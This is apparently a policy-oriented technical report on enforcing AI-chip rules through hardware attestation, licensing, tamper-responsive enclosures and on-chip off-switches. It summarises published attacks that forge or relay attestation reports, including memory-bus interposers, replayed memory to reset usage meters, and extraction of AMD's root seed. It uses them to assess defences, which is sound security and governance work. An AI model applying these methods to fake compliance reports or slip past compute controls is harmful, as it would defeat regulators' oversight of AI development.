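A debugger that controls the reporting code could make an unlocked chip report that it is locked. The chip can prevent this by deriving its signing key partly from its debug state, so that unlocking it changes the key. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs already create the key that signs their reports from a fused secret and measurements of their firmware. Adding the debug state would extend this method, but it would work only if the debugger can't access the fused secret.

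#### Separate keys for each chip

If two chips share an unlocking secret, an attacker who extracts it from one can unlock the other. In Moore's comparison of BMC makers, one maker protected stored passwords with a single key included in all its firmware, so anyone who downloaded the firmware could decrypt passwords taken from any of those controllers. Another maker kept a different key in a secure component on each board. If unlocking requires a signed permission instead of a secret, chips can safely share a public key, but each permission should name a single chip and expire after one use.

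#### Logging every unlock

*Self-HWDebug* recommends logging access to debug interfaces and auditing them regularly. The best place for the log is the maker's signing server, because the owner can't edit it there. Each entry should record the chip, the engineer, the reason and the level of access. The regulator should receive a copy of each entry immediately.

The regulator can then compare the log with the unlock counts in the chips' reports. If a chip reports two unlocks but the log shows only one, someone has unlocked it without a recorded permission, perhaps through a flaw or a stolen signing key. This is manageable even for a large fleet. If 1% of 10,000 chips went back for repair in a year, the regulator would have about 100 cases to check. A chip that doesn't come back from repair should lose its licence until someone finds it.

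## Assessing whether a chip's report about itself can be trusted

An inspector inside a data centre can look for broken seals, attach instruments or take a chip away for testing. A regulator who can't visit has only the attestation report, which arrives over the owner's network. Checks on firmware versions, debug settings and unlock counts all depend on that report, as does any decision to renew a licence based on reported use. An owner who can produce a passing report at will can defeat all of these checks.

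Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes confidential computing as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Remote governance needs a similar separation, in which the owner runs the chip but the maker is supposed to keep the signing key out of the owner's reach. An assessor must check whether the owner can still get that key, and whether a genuine report could describe the wrong machine.

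### How an H100 reports on itself

Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of the process on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip.

1. At the factory, Nvidia writes a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses. Only SEC2 can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to create an attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU then signs a certificate for the attestation key with its identity key.
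3. A verification program on the server collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia. Three of them come from Nvidia's driver, which an attacker might control, so the program replaces the topmost certificate with its own trusted copy. It also asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
4. The GPU sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records with fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions.
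5. The program downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct fingerprints for those versions and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

It is unclear which engine on the chip performs attestation. An Nvidia talk attributed it to the FSP, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because both engines are inside the trusted part of the chip. But an assessor needs to know which engine it is to decide which firmware to audit.

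### Why the report depends on the CPU

The verification program runs on the owner's server, so a remote regulator needs evidence that the owner hasn't altered it. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU provides this evidence by signing a report on the software that the virtual machine loaded. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, therefore calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor".

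A regulator could also check the GPU's report directly, because anyone can verify Nvidia's signature on it. This would show that a genuine GPU with approved firmware produced the report, but not which software was sending it work. The confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the keys for their encrypted connection. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

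| What the regulator wants to know | Whose signature supports it |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine H100 with a particular identity | The GPU's |
| The GPU loaded approved firmware and is in confidential mode | The GPU's |
| Approved software is giving the GPU its work | The CPU's |
| The GPU and CPU are in the same server | Neither, unless the design links the two reports |
| The server is in the declared building | Neither |

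A designer should have the GPU itself sign as many facts as possible. If the GPU's report included its licence number and usage count, an attacker who had broken only the CPU's protection could not change them. Nvidia would have to add these entries to its firmware.

### How AMD ties keys to firmware versions

AMD's first confidential virtual machines signed their reports with a key that never changed. The firmware version was just an entry in the report. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, steal the key and sign a report that gave a newer version. AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own key.

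Each key comes from a secret number called a seed. The chip's fuses hold the root seed, which belongs to the highest possible firmware version. Hashing one version's seed produces the seed for the version below it. A good hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so firmware can work out the seeds of older versions but not those of newer ones.

Suppose a chip has five possible versions and uses a very weak hash that squares a number, writes the result with four digits and keeps the middle two. The root seed is 67.

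| Version | Seed | How the chip computes it | Keys that this version could create |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | Reads it from the fuses | 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 67² = 4489 | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 48² = 2304 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 30² = 0900 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 90² = 8100 | 1 |

If the owner loads version 3, the chip's start-up code hashes the root seed, 67, twice and gives the result, 30, to the firmware. It also erases the intermediate value, 48, and blocks access to 67 until the next power cycle. An attacker who takes over version 3 can create the keys for versions 3, 2 and 1. If a regulator requires version 4, the signature has to match AMD's certificate for version 4 on that chip, which requires a key made from 48. In this toy example, the attacker could find 48 by trying all 100 two-digit numbers, but a real seed has 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 possibilities.

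AMD's real version numbers run from 0 to 255. On Milan processors, the chip repeats the process for the bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode, so the final key depends on all three versions.

### The extraction of Milan's root seed

The whole chain depends on keeping the root seed secret. In work that became public in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor using only software.

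The researchers started from the old firmware that Milan still accepts, the situation version-tied keys are meant for. In the toy example, the attacker would have 30 and could not get 48 or 67. The chip's block on reading the seed's fuses also worked. But a separate circuit writes to those fuses, and the researchers could recover the seed with write access alone, using either of two methods. They could not tell whether AMD had left write protection out of the hardware or had shipped the chips with it switched off.

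Anyone with the root seed can create the key for every version. If a verifier raised the minimum version it accepts after a flaw such as EntrySign, an attacker with the seed could put that version number in a forged report.

Each chip has its own seed, so an owner can't use the seed from one chip to impersonate somebody else's server. But a program that holds the seed can run anywhere and could sign reports for many unprotected machines. Those reports would all carry the same chip identity, so a regulator could notice the reuse.

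Shen and Qin reported the flaw to AMD on 8 April 2026, and on 29 April AMD declined to act because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But version-tied keys are meant to protect new versions after someone breaks an old one, so they have to withstand attacks that start this way.

The researchers suggest several changes, mainly for future chips:

- Add a permanent write lock to the fuses that hold the seed.
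- Switch on the error checks that AMD designed for the seed but left disabled, so that the chip detects most tampering with it.
- Create the key from a fingerprint of the firmware as well as its version number, much as Nvidia's GPUs do. AMD could then no longer release several versions of its firmware under one number, and a server could no longer use the chain to sign as an older version.

An owner with the right tools could already extract Milan's seed. Shen and Qin cite a 2021 attack that extracted seeds from AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors by disturbing their voltage, which usually requires opening the server. The new attack doesn't, and its code is public, so an owner could repeat it on many machines with little effort. The researchers demonstrated it only on Milan, so an assessor should ask AMD whether its later processors block writes to the seed's fuses.

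### The memory-bus attacks of autumn 2025

Other researchers obtained Intel's attestation keys by attacking the connection between the processor and its memory. Two teams published three attacks in September and October 2025. All three use an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker has to open the server to install it.

The attacks affect two Intel technologies as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects individual programs, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects whole virtual machines. The general name for this kind of protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

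| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Systems affected | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 |
| What the interposer does | Reads encrypted data | Redirects memory addresses | Reads encrypted data |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
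| Reported time | Under 45 minutes | Not given | About 15 minutes |
| Main result | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Read and changed protected memory | Extracted keys that can sign SGX and TDX reports |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for their TEE.fail attack from second-hand parts. They note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Battering RAM requires only limited physical access to a server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack.

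#### Why encrypted memory leaked secrets

The attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program writes "valid", then "expired", then "valid" again to one address, an observer who can't read the words can still see that the first and third values match. An observer who watches a program handle predictable data can build a dictionary that links encrypted values to their contents. WireTap and TEE.fail used this method to recover secret keys without breaking the encryption itself.

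Battering RAM works because an old encrypted value is still valid when put back at the same address. The Hacker News (2025) reported that its interposer can corrupt or replay encrypted memory, so an owner could use it to reset a usage meter to last week's total. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explains that the interposer also gets past the start-up checks chipmakers added after BadRAM, because it behaves normally while the server starts.

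Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption and would have resisted these attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to a weaker method to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

#### What the stolen keys allowed

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". They could then sign false reports for software running without protection. According to the Ritual employee's post, one false report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed Intel's check with the top status. The check confirmed that the signature was genuine. A careful verifier would also have compared the fingerprints with a list of approved software, but an attacker could pass that comparison too by copying the approved values.

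On AMD, by contrast, the researchers recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside the confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's technologies hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. A usage meter on an AMD server would still be at risk if it signed its totals with its own key.

TEE.fail also let the researchers run GPU work without protection while passing Nvidia's check. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own and used the Intel keys to fake the CPU's side of the evidence, so they did not have to break the GPU or extract an Nvidia key. They demonstrated this on a programming notebook and a chatbot interface. A company could use the same method to claim that a training run took place on protected, metered GPUs when it used others.

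### Whether "out of scope" is an adequate answer

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) also kept to that position and did not plan to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also confirmed that software and firmware can't fix it. The affected servers will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are used.

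The exclusion does little to weaken rules on cloud customers, because they would need an insider to install an interposer in a guarded building. A server's owner already has physical access, and 15 minutes would fit into an ordinary repair. An assessor should treat the makers' notices as written confirmation that a passing report is not evidence that an owner with tools has left the server unmodified.

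Chip makers' access to keys is a further problem for international agreements. *TEE Anchor* states that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret used to create it. The Ritual employee speculates that a government could force Intel or AMD to hand over the root keys for particular chips. If so, a state could forge reports for its own data centres without opening a server. A rival would therefore have reason to doubt reports from chips whose maker the other side controls, even if every memory connection were secure.

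### Forged reports and relayed reports

A forged report contains false information signed with a stolen key. A relayed report is accurate and correctly signed, but it comes from a machine other than the one the regulator asked about. TEE.fail's GPU demonstration combined a forged Intel report with a relayed Nvidia report.

The regulator's fresh random number doesn't prevent relaying, because the owner can forward it to a machine in the approved state and send back that machine's answer. If the regulator accepts an answer from any genuine server, an owner who declares 1,000 servers can keep only one in the approved state and use it to answer for all of them.

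A register of chip identities prevents this, because the regulator asks for a report from one particular chip and no other chip can sign with that chip's key. But the register doesn't show which chip did the work. The owner could let a registered GPU answer the regulator while an unregistered one trains the model. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a similar problem on the internet, where a valid identity and a valid attestation report can belong to different endpoints. A hostile endpoint could read a customer's request and pass it to the genuine service, and the customer would still receive the expected answer.

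*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relaying with a secret specific to each machine. Protected software that helps produce the report encrypts the verifier's random number with this secret, and the protected application the verifier is checking has to decrypt it. If the owner has forwarded the request to another machine, the secrets differ and decryption fails. The method works only while the owner can't extract the secret.

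### Defences

#### Linking the CPU's and GPU's reports

A verifier that checks the CPU's report and the GPU's report separately can't tell whether they came from the same server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that rents GPUs from anonymous owners and links the two reports. About every 72 minutes, a checker sends a fresh random number to each server. Software in the server's confidential virtual machine puts the GPU's report inside the CPU's report, and the CPU signs the combination. A 90-day training run would produce about 1,800 linked reports per server.

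The link is only as secure as the CPU's key, because an owner with a stolen Intel key could put another machine's GPU report inside a false CPU report. The platform's recommended processors include fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, both of which Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. The platform also ties each virtual machine to its owner's network address, which makes the machine harder to copy to another site but doesn't reveal an interposer.

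In a stronger design, the GPU would also sign a fingerprint of its encrypted connection to the CPU, so that the reports are linked in both directions. The owner would then have to connect a real GPU for each report, rather than reuse an answer from elsewhere. This would not prove that the GPU did the declared work, so the usage count should come from the GPU.

Linked reports of this kind require confidential mode, which slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode slowed well-configured models in use by about 1% to 3%. It slowed training by 10% to 13% because the GPUs had to encrypt their traffic to each other. If the same percentages applied to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the developer would lose the work of 1,000 to 1,300 of them. Developers would have good reason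 to object to a rule requiring this mode throughout training.

#### Revocation

Revocation lets a verifier reject a key even though its signatures are still mathematically valid. It works only after somebody discovers that the key has leaked, and an owner who extracts a key from their own server won't report it. A regulator should look for signs of a copied key, such as:

- one chip identity answering from two places at once;
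- more reported work than one chip could do;
- a firmware version that the maker never released.

*TEE Anchor* notes that revocation through a chip maker can take time, because somebody has to report the compromise before the maker can act. A regulator should therefore keep its own revocation list so that it can reject a chip immediately. It should also treat an unanswered revocation check as a failure, since the chip's owner controls the network and could block the request.

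An owner can extract a seed from a Milan chip without leaving any sign in later reports, so revoking individual keys is not enough. This is another reason to exclude the whole chip model wherever the owner is the adversary.

#### Fresh encryption and integrity checks

New processors could prevent the memory-bus attacks by changing the encryption with every write to memory, so that repeated data no longer looks the same. They would also need an integrity check to detect altered data, and a counter or similar record to detect old data put back in memory. Intel's version of SGX for personal computers changed its encryption with every write, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel dropped it partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* also reports that a robust hardware fix is unlikely soon.

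Some of Intel's newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't prevent attacks like TEE.fail, which read memory without changing it. A regulator that accepts these processors should require the integrity mode but not assume the attestation key is safe.

An H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't insert an interposer as easily as in a memory slot. Sources disagree about whether Nvidia encrypts this memory. *C8s* states that confidential mode extends memory encryption to the GPU, but Gu and colleagues write that the data there has to be unencrypted while the GPU works on it. It is safer to assume that only the difficulty of opening the package protects the data.

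#### Evidence of physical custody

Current reports can't rule out an interposer, so a regulator needs separate evidence of who physically controls the server. Most methods link a CPU's unique identity to an organisation that vouches for its security.

| Method | Who vouches for the server | Which technology it covers | Main weakness for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-provider key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organisations |
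| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | SGX and TDX | The owner may be the adversary |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that issues certificates | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent | The organisation may be careless or dishonest |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The data-centre operator, through a security chip called a TPM | TDX in the prototype | The operator may be the adversary, and the TPM may have flaws |
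| Human witnesses | People who check the server in person | Any | Visits are slow and don't show what happens afterwards |

In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs a certificate for each CPU it controls. The verifier compares the identity in that certificate with the one in the attestation report. The check works even if an attacker has stolen a key from another server, because the CPU maker's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's identity. It took about 5 extra milliseconds in tests. *Proof of Cloud* instead links the attestation report to measurements from the TPM, which can also provide evidence about the host's software. Reading a TPM report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, which is negligible for a check that happens a few times a day.

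Cloud companies already provide some of this evidence. Rezabek et al. (2026) report that Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud and that Microsoft issues its own tokens after checking a machine. But according to the Ritual employee's post, Google did not sign anything that tied a TDX processor to its buildings. Somebody could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked like one from Google's data centre.

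According to the same post, every blockchain network that relied on attestation and published a response to these attacks either already limited who could join or added a limit afterwards, and none continued to admit machines solely because they had a valid report.

A regulator can adapt these methods by issuing the certificates itself. An inspector would register each CPU and GPU after seeing them installed, and seals or a neutral host would protect the chips between inspections. If the rule is meant to restrain the owner, a certificate issued by the owner should be treated as weak evidence.

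Registration also has to deal with keys extracted before the inspector arrived. Intel's servers have a factory reset that creates a new platform identity, so the inspector should require a reset before registering the server. A Milan server's seed is in fuses, and a reset can't replace it. If the server has ever been under the control of somebody the regulator doesn't trust, no later inspection can make its reports reliable again.

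## Choosing defences

A stolen attestation key can make a rule based on reports ineffective, but it does much less harm to a rule based on licences, because checking a licence requires only a public key. All three main designs can use licences, but they check them in different places, which changes what an attacker has to defeat.

| | Firmware licensing | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
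| Where the check runs | Existing controllers on the GPU | A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure | Thousands of small circuit blocks |
| What the design removes from the trusted computing base | The driver, the kernel, the hypervisor and their administrators | The same, and most of the GPU's own firmware | The same, and all firmware that an update can change |
| What still has to work | GPU firmware and start-up code, version fuses, the maker's signing key, the regulator's key | The guarantee processor and its firmware, the enclosure, the approvers' keys | The block design, the chip's layout, the factory, the licensing key |
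| Extra hardware | None | A processor, sensors, an enclosure and usually a battery | About 0.5% more transistors, before extra protection |
| Time needed | Three months for a prototype, up to a year for release | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, if makers build it into new ones | Probably similar, since it also needs new chips |

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the estimate for firmware, and Petrie and Aarne give the one for FlexHEG. Both estimates assume that chip makers cooperate. They also come from people who favour the designs, so a planner should treat them as optimistic.

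### Firmware licensing on existing chips

To get licences, an owner sends the regulator a list of its chips' identities through a website or, for chips with no internet connection, by email. The regulator checks that the owner may use those chips and signs a licence for each. Petrie would not let the chip maker decide who gets licences, because it might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer, but the maker could distribute approved licences from its existing servers. The GPU's firmware then checks the licence and counts down its allowance, and the chip halts when the allowance runs out.

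A licence also ends when the GPU loses power, because the GPU has nowhere safe to store the remaining allowance. Frequent restarts therefore waste licences. If 100 fuse bits are free and each licence takes one, a server that restarts every week will use them all in less than two years.

In Petrie's alternative, which doesn't use up fuses, the GPU sends out a request containing a fresh random number at each start and waits for the regulator to sign it. This suits servers that restart often, but the regulator has to answer at any hour, probably with an automatic system. The signing key would then be on a networked machine, where it is easier to steal than the offline key a regulator can use to prepare licences in advance.

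The most serious single point of failure is the maker's signing key. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so anyone who can sign firmware can substitute their own key or delete the licence check. Dividing the regulator's private key among several agencies would not prevent this. An exploitable firmware release or a way to stop the firmware from halting the chip would do similar damage. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations the chip must perform often. The firmware could also compare several clocks and cancel the licence if they disagree.

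Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Firmware licensing fails this test against software attacks, because one memory-handling flaw could let owners bypass the licence check on every chip that runs the same version. Rohlf adds that patching is harder when the adversary has the device. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that licensing can force owners to update, because their chips will eventually need new licences from the regulator. But an owner who has already bypassed the check needs no more licences, so this protects only chips whose owners haven't yet used the flaw.

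Firmware licensing is still worth having if the regulator makes only modest claims for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firmware features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, with no expectation of perfect security. The licence check should also be easier to write than Nvidia's mining limiter, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another.

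### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

With FlexHEG, the permission can be a licence, a firmware update or both. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree). The guarantee processor accepts a change only if it carries the required signatures. It also blocks a chip that has gone about three months without an update, though the approvers can shorten or lengthen that period.

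An expiry date needs a trustworthy clock. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, puts the clock under the same tamper detection as the rest of the device. An owner who controls the hypervisor then gains nothing by changing the server's time.

#### What passing all traffic through one processor costs

In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor controls the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. If the processor blocks that route, the chip gets no new work, whatever its firmware does. The chip's firmware is then no longer part of the trusted computing base for stopping the chip, unless a rule relies on counters inside the chip.

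The interlock also has to encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte, and an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Its links to other GPUs carry up to 900 GB a second, so encrypting that traffic would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for the connection to the rest of the server and 11% for the chip's own memory. The enclosure should contain the memory so that this traffic needs no encryption.

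These figures cover arithmetic but not delay. Ansari considers the slowdown from passing all traffic through a guarantee processor an open engineering question, and only a working prototype can settle it.

A quicker option is to replace the network card that links a server to the rest of the cluster. Outside companies could make the new card, and it could go into existing servers. However, traffic on direct links between GPUs doesn't pass through the card, so GPUs linked this way could keep working as a small group. This option therefore suits a limit on large training runs better than a ban on all use. An owner could also remove the card, unless an enclosure protects the connection. Large cloud companies have their own custom network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

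#### How the enclosure responds

A tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors can detect lasers, sudden temperature changes and voltage disturbances. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner disconnects the power.

After detecting an intrusion, the device has to disable the chip before the attacker can intervene. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

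- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the chip itself, so it could be added to existing products.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a new chip, which would stop working once they closed.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, could destroy parts of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

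A different approach derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. It needs no battery, but creating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Destroying the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware, to run. One leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could then let every chip run without its key.

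The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around particular parts, but they are more likely to contain something that breaks. If 5% of GPUs needed repair in a year, about 97.5% of sealed racks with 72 GPUs would contain at least one that did. Those racks would need spare GPUs inside them, or somebody would have to open them.

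#### Where FlexHEG could fail

A flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware or the theft of enough approval keys could affect every device. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and comparing their outputs. With a majority vote, one bad processor can neither free the chip from its restrictions nor block it, but if all three had to agree, one could block it.

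Nobody has published a price for the device. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. These figures are targets for a designer, not estimates of the device's cost.

### Embedded off-switches

Each security block on the chip starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. The block then generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends through its owner to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance, which runs down as the chip works. An old licence won't work again, because the block will almost certainly never produce the same number twice. Petrie calculated that after about 36 trillion licences, a new number would have about a 1 in 10^25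 chance of matching an old one.

The number of signatures is a practical problem. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and each block needs two licences a day, a fleet of 10,000 chips would need 200 million signatures a day, or about 2,300 a second. The licensing authority would have to keep its key on fast machines that are always available, which exposes the key more than a monthly signing session in a vault would.

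The chips also have to send data out. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but that is only enough for a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. For 10,000 blocks, the random numbers alone take up 160 kilobytes. Operators of data centres with no outside connection may object, because someone could disguise stolen data as random numbers.

#### The area estimate

A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors. The random-number source can be as small as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000, which leaves a little room for the allowance counter and the piece of essential logic that the block controls. Ten thousand blocks then take

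10,000 × 40,000 = 400,000,000 transistors,

and 400 million is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

This sum doesn't include several protections that Petrie recommends elsewhere, such as detectors for voltage disturbances, duplicate counters, and circuits that hide a block's activity from someone measuring its power use. It also omits the wiring that carries random numbers and licences across the chip. A share of transistors isn't the same as a share of area, because transistors pack more tightly in memory than in logic. Size alone is still unlikely to rule the design out, because the total would be only 1.5% even if the protections tripled the size of each block.

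Reliability may be harder to achieve. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks, but a single block that fails shut may be enough to make an honest owner's chip produce errors. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure. The maker would also have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the circuits around them.

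#### Where the off-switches could fail

The licensing key is the main single point of failure, because a thief could use it to license every block that trusts it. A design flaw common to all the blocks would be almost as bad, and the maker could not correct it after manufacture.

One of the alternative blocks that Petrie suggests mixing in uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the licensing authority also knows, and requests 50 of them at random for each licence. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most 5,000 of the bits, and so knows about half of the 50 in the next request. Guessing the other 25 takes about 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, which is roughly a year if the block allows one attempt a second. An owner who could keep restarting the block until it requested mostly known bits would need less time. The variant is still useful because it would survive a mathematical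 break of the signature scheme, but it adds little protection against theft if the authority stores the secret bits with the signing key.

### Open roots of trust

All three designs depend on a small component that outsiders have to trust. OpenTitan, one candidate for FlexHEG's guarantee processor, is an open-source design for such a component. Caliptra is another, meant to be built into a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU.

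Anyone can inspect an open design for mistakes like AMD's use of a published example key. Openness matters even more under a treaty, because a rival state can check for a back door itself. It also weakens security less than chip makers might fear, because secrecy gives little lasting protection. Rohlf advises designers to assume that a hostile state will extract the firmware or steal its source code.

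A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning a random sample of finished chips and comparing the scans with the design. They also suggest running the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure should make unexpected additions easier to spot.

An open root of trust also doesn't let outsiders review the closed parts of the GPU. For example, it can confirm that Nvidia signed the GSP's firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Enclosures are even harder to open to review, because their makers often rely partly on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the highest-rated commercial enclosures resist tampering.

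### Seals and inspection

Tamper-evident seals can be added to servers already in use, without the chip maker's help. They are most useful when the regulator can act on what an inspector finds. If chips are missing or a seal is broken, the regulator can refuse to renew those chips' licences, so a smuggler can use them only until the current licences expire.

A single inspection cannot ensure that chips stay where they were installed. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A seal attaching each server to its rack would have revealed the move to a returning inspector, but only after the chips had gone.

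The Chip Security Act would count "periodic" audits as a security mechanism, but Rehman objects that they wouldn't have to be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or move evidence elsewhere. A regulator that relies on seals should therefore have the power to visit at short notice. Inspectors should also photograph each seal's unique markings when they attach it, so that they can tell if someone has replaced it.

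### The objection that enforcement adds a weakness

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that a built-in way to disable chips would itself be a security flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged trust in the systems that used it. Nvidia does not object to optional software that customers control.

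The statement came after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) identifies the regulator as the Cyberspace Administration of China. It wanted to know whether the H20, an AI chip that the United States had just allowed Nvidia to export again, contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did. A chip with a real off-switch would be much harder to defend to a foreign buyer.

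Lennart Heim, a prominent researcher on the regulation of computing power, doubts that remote enforcement through hardware is ready. A paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, which Ansari quotes, calls it "highly speculative" and "unproven". In other work that Ansari cites, Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible for cloud companies to collect usage data and refuse service. This supports using cloud companies first where they can do the job, though it doesn't help with chips that a smuggler owns.

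Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret controls and weaker against a licence that the buyer knows about. CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, as a built-in control that protects customers well. But Rohlf notes that far more would be at stake in breaking an export rule than in breaking into an iPhone, so attackers would spend far more on it.

Nvidia already has part of this power, since it could sign firmware that stops a chip from working. An owner can decline an update today, but a chip with a licence check stops unless its owner gets a new licence. The licence therefore adds a new dependence, even if nobody attacks it.

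### Reducing that weakness

#### Several key holders

A thief with only the licensing key can free chips from their limits but can't disable them, because a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. To disable a fleet, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key, stop licences from reaching the chips, or use the maker's key to distribute firmware that doesn't run. A good arrangement has to prevent both theft and loss of keys, but guarding against one makes it harder to guard against the other.

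Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign. As an illustration, suppose that the parties fail independently, and that each has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over five years and a separate 5% chance of losing the key or refusing to use it.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
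| Two of three holders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three holders | 0.01% | 14% |

Two of three is the best of these choices when both dangers matter. The advantage shrinks if the holders are not really independent. For example, three agencies of one government could use the same vulnerable software or receive the same political order.

Each holder should keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in different places. Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from one theft, if the holders store them apart.

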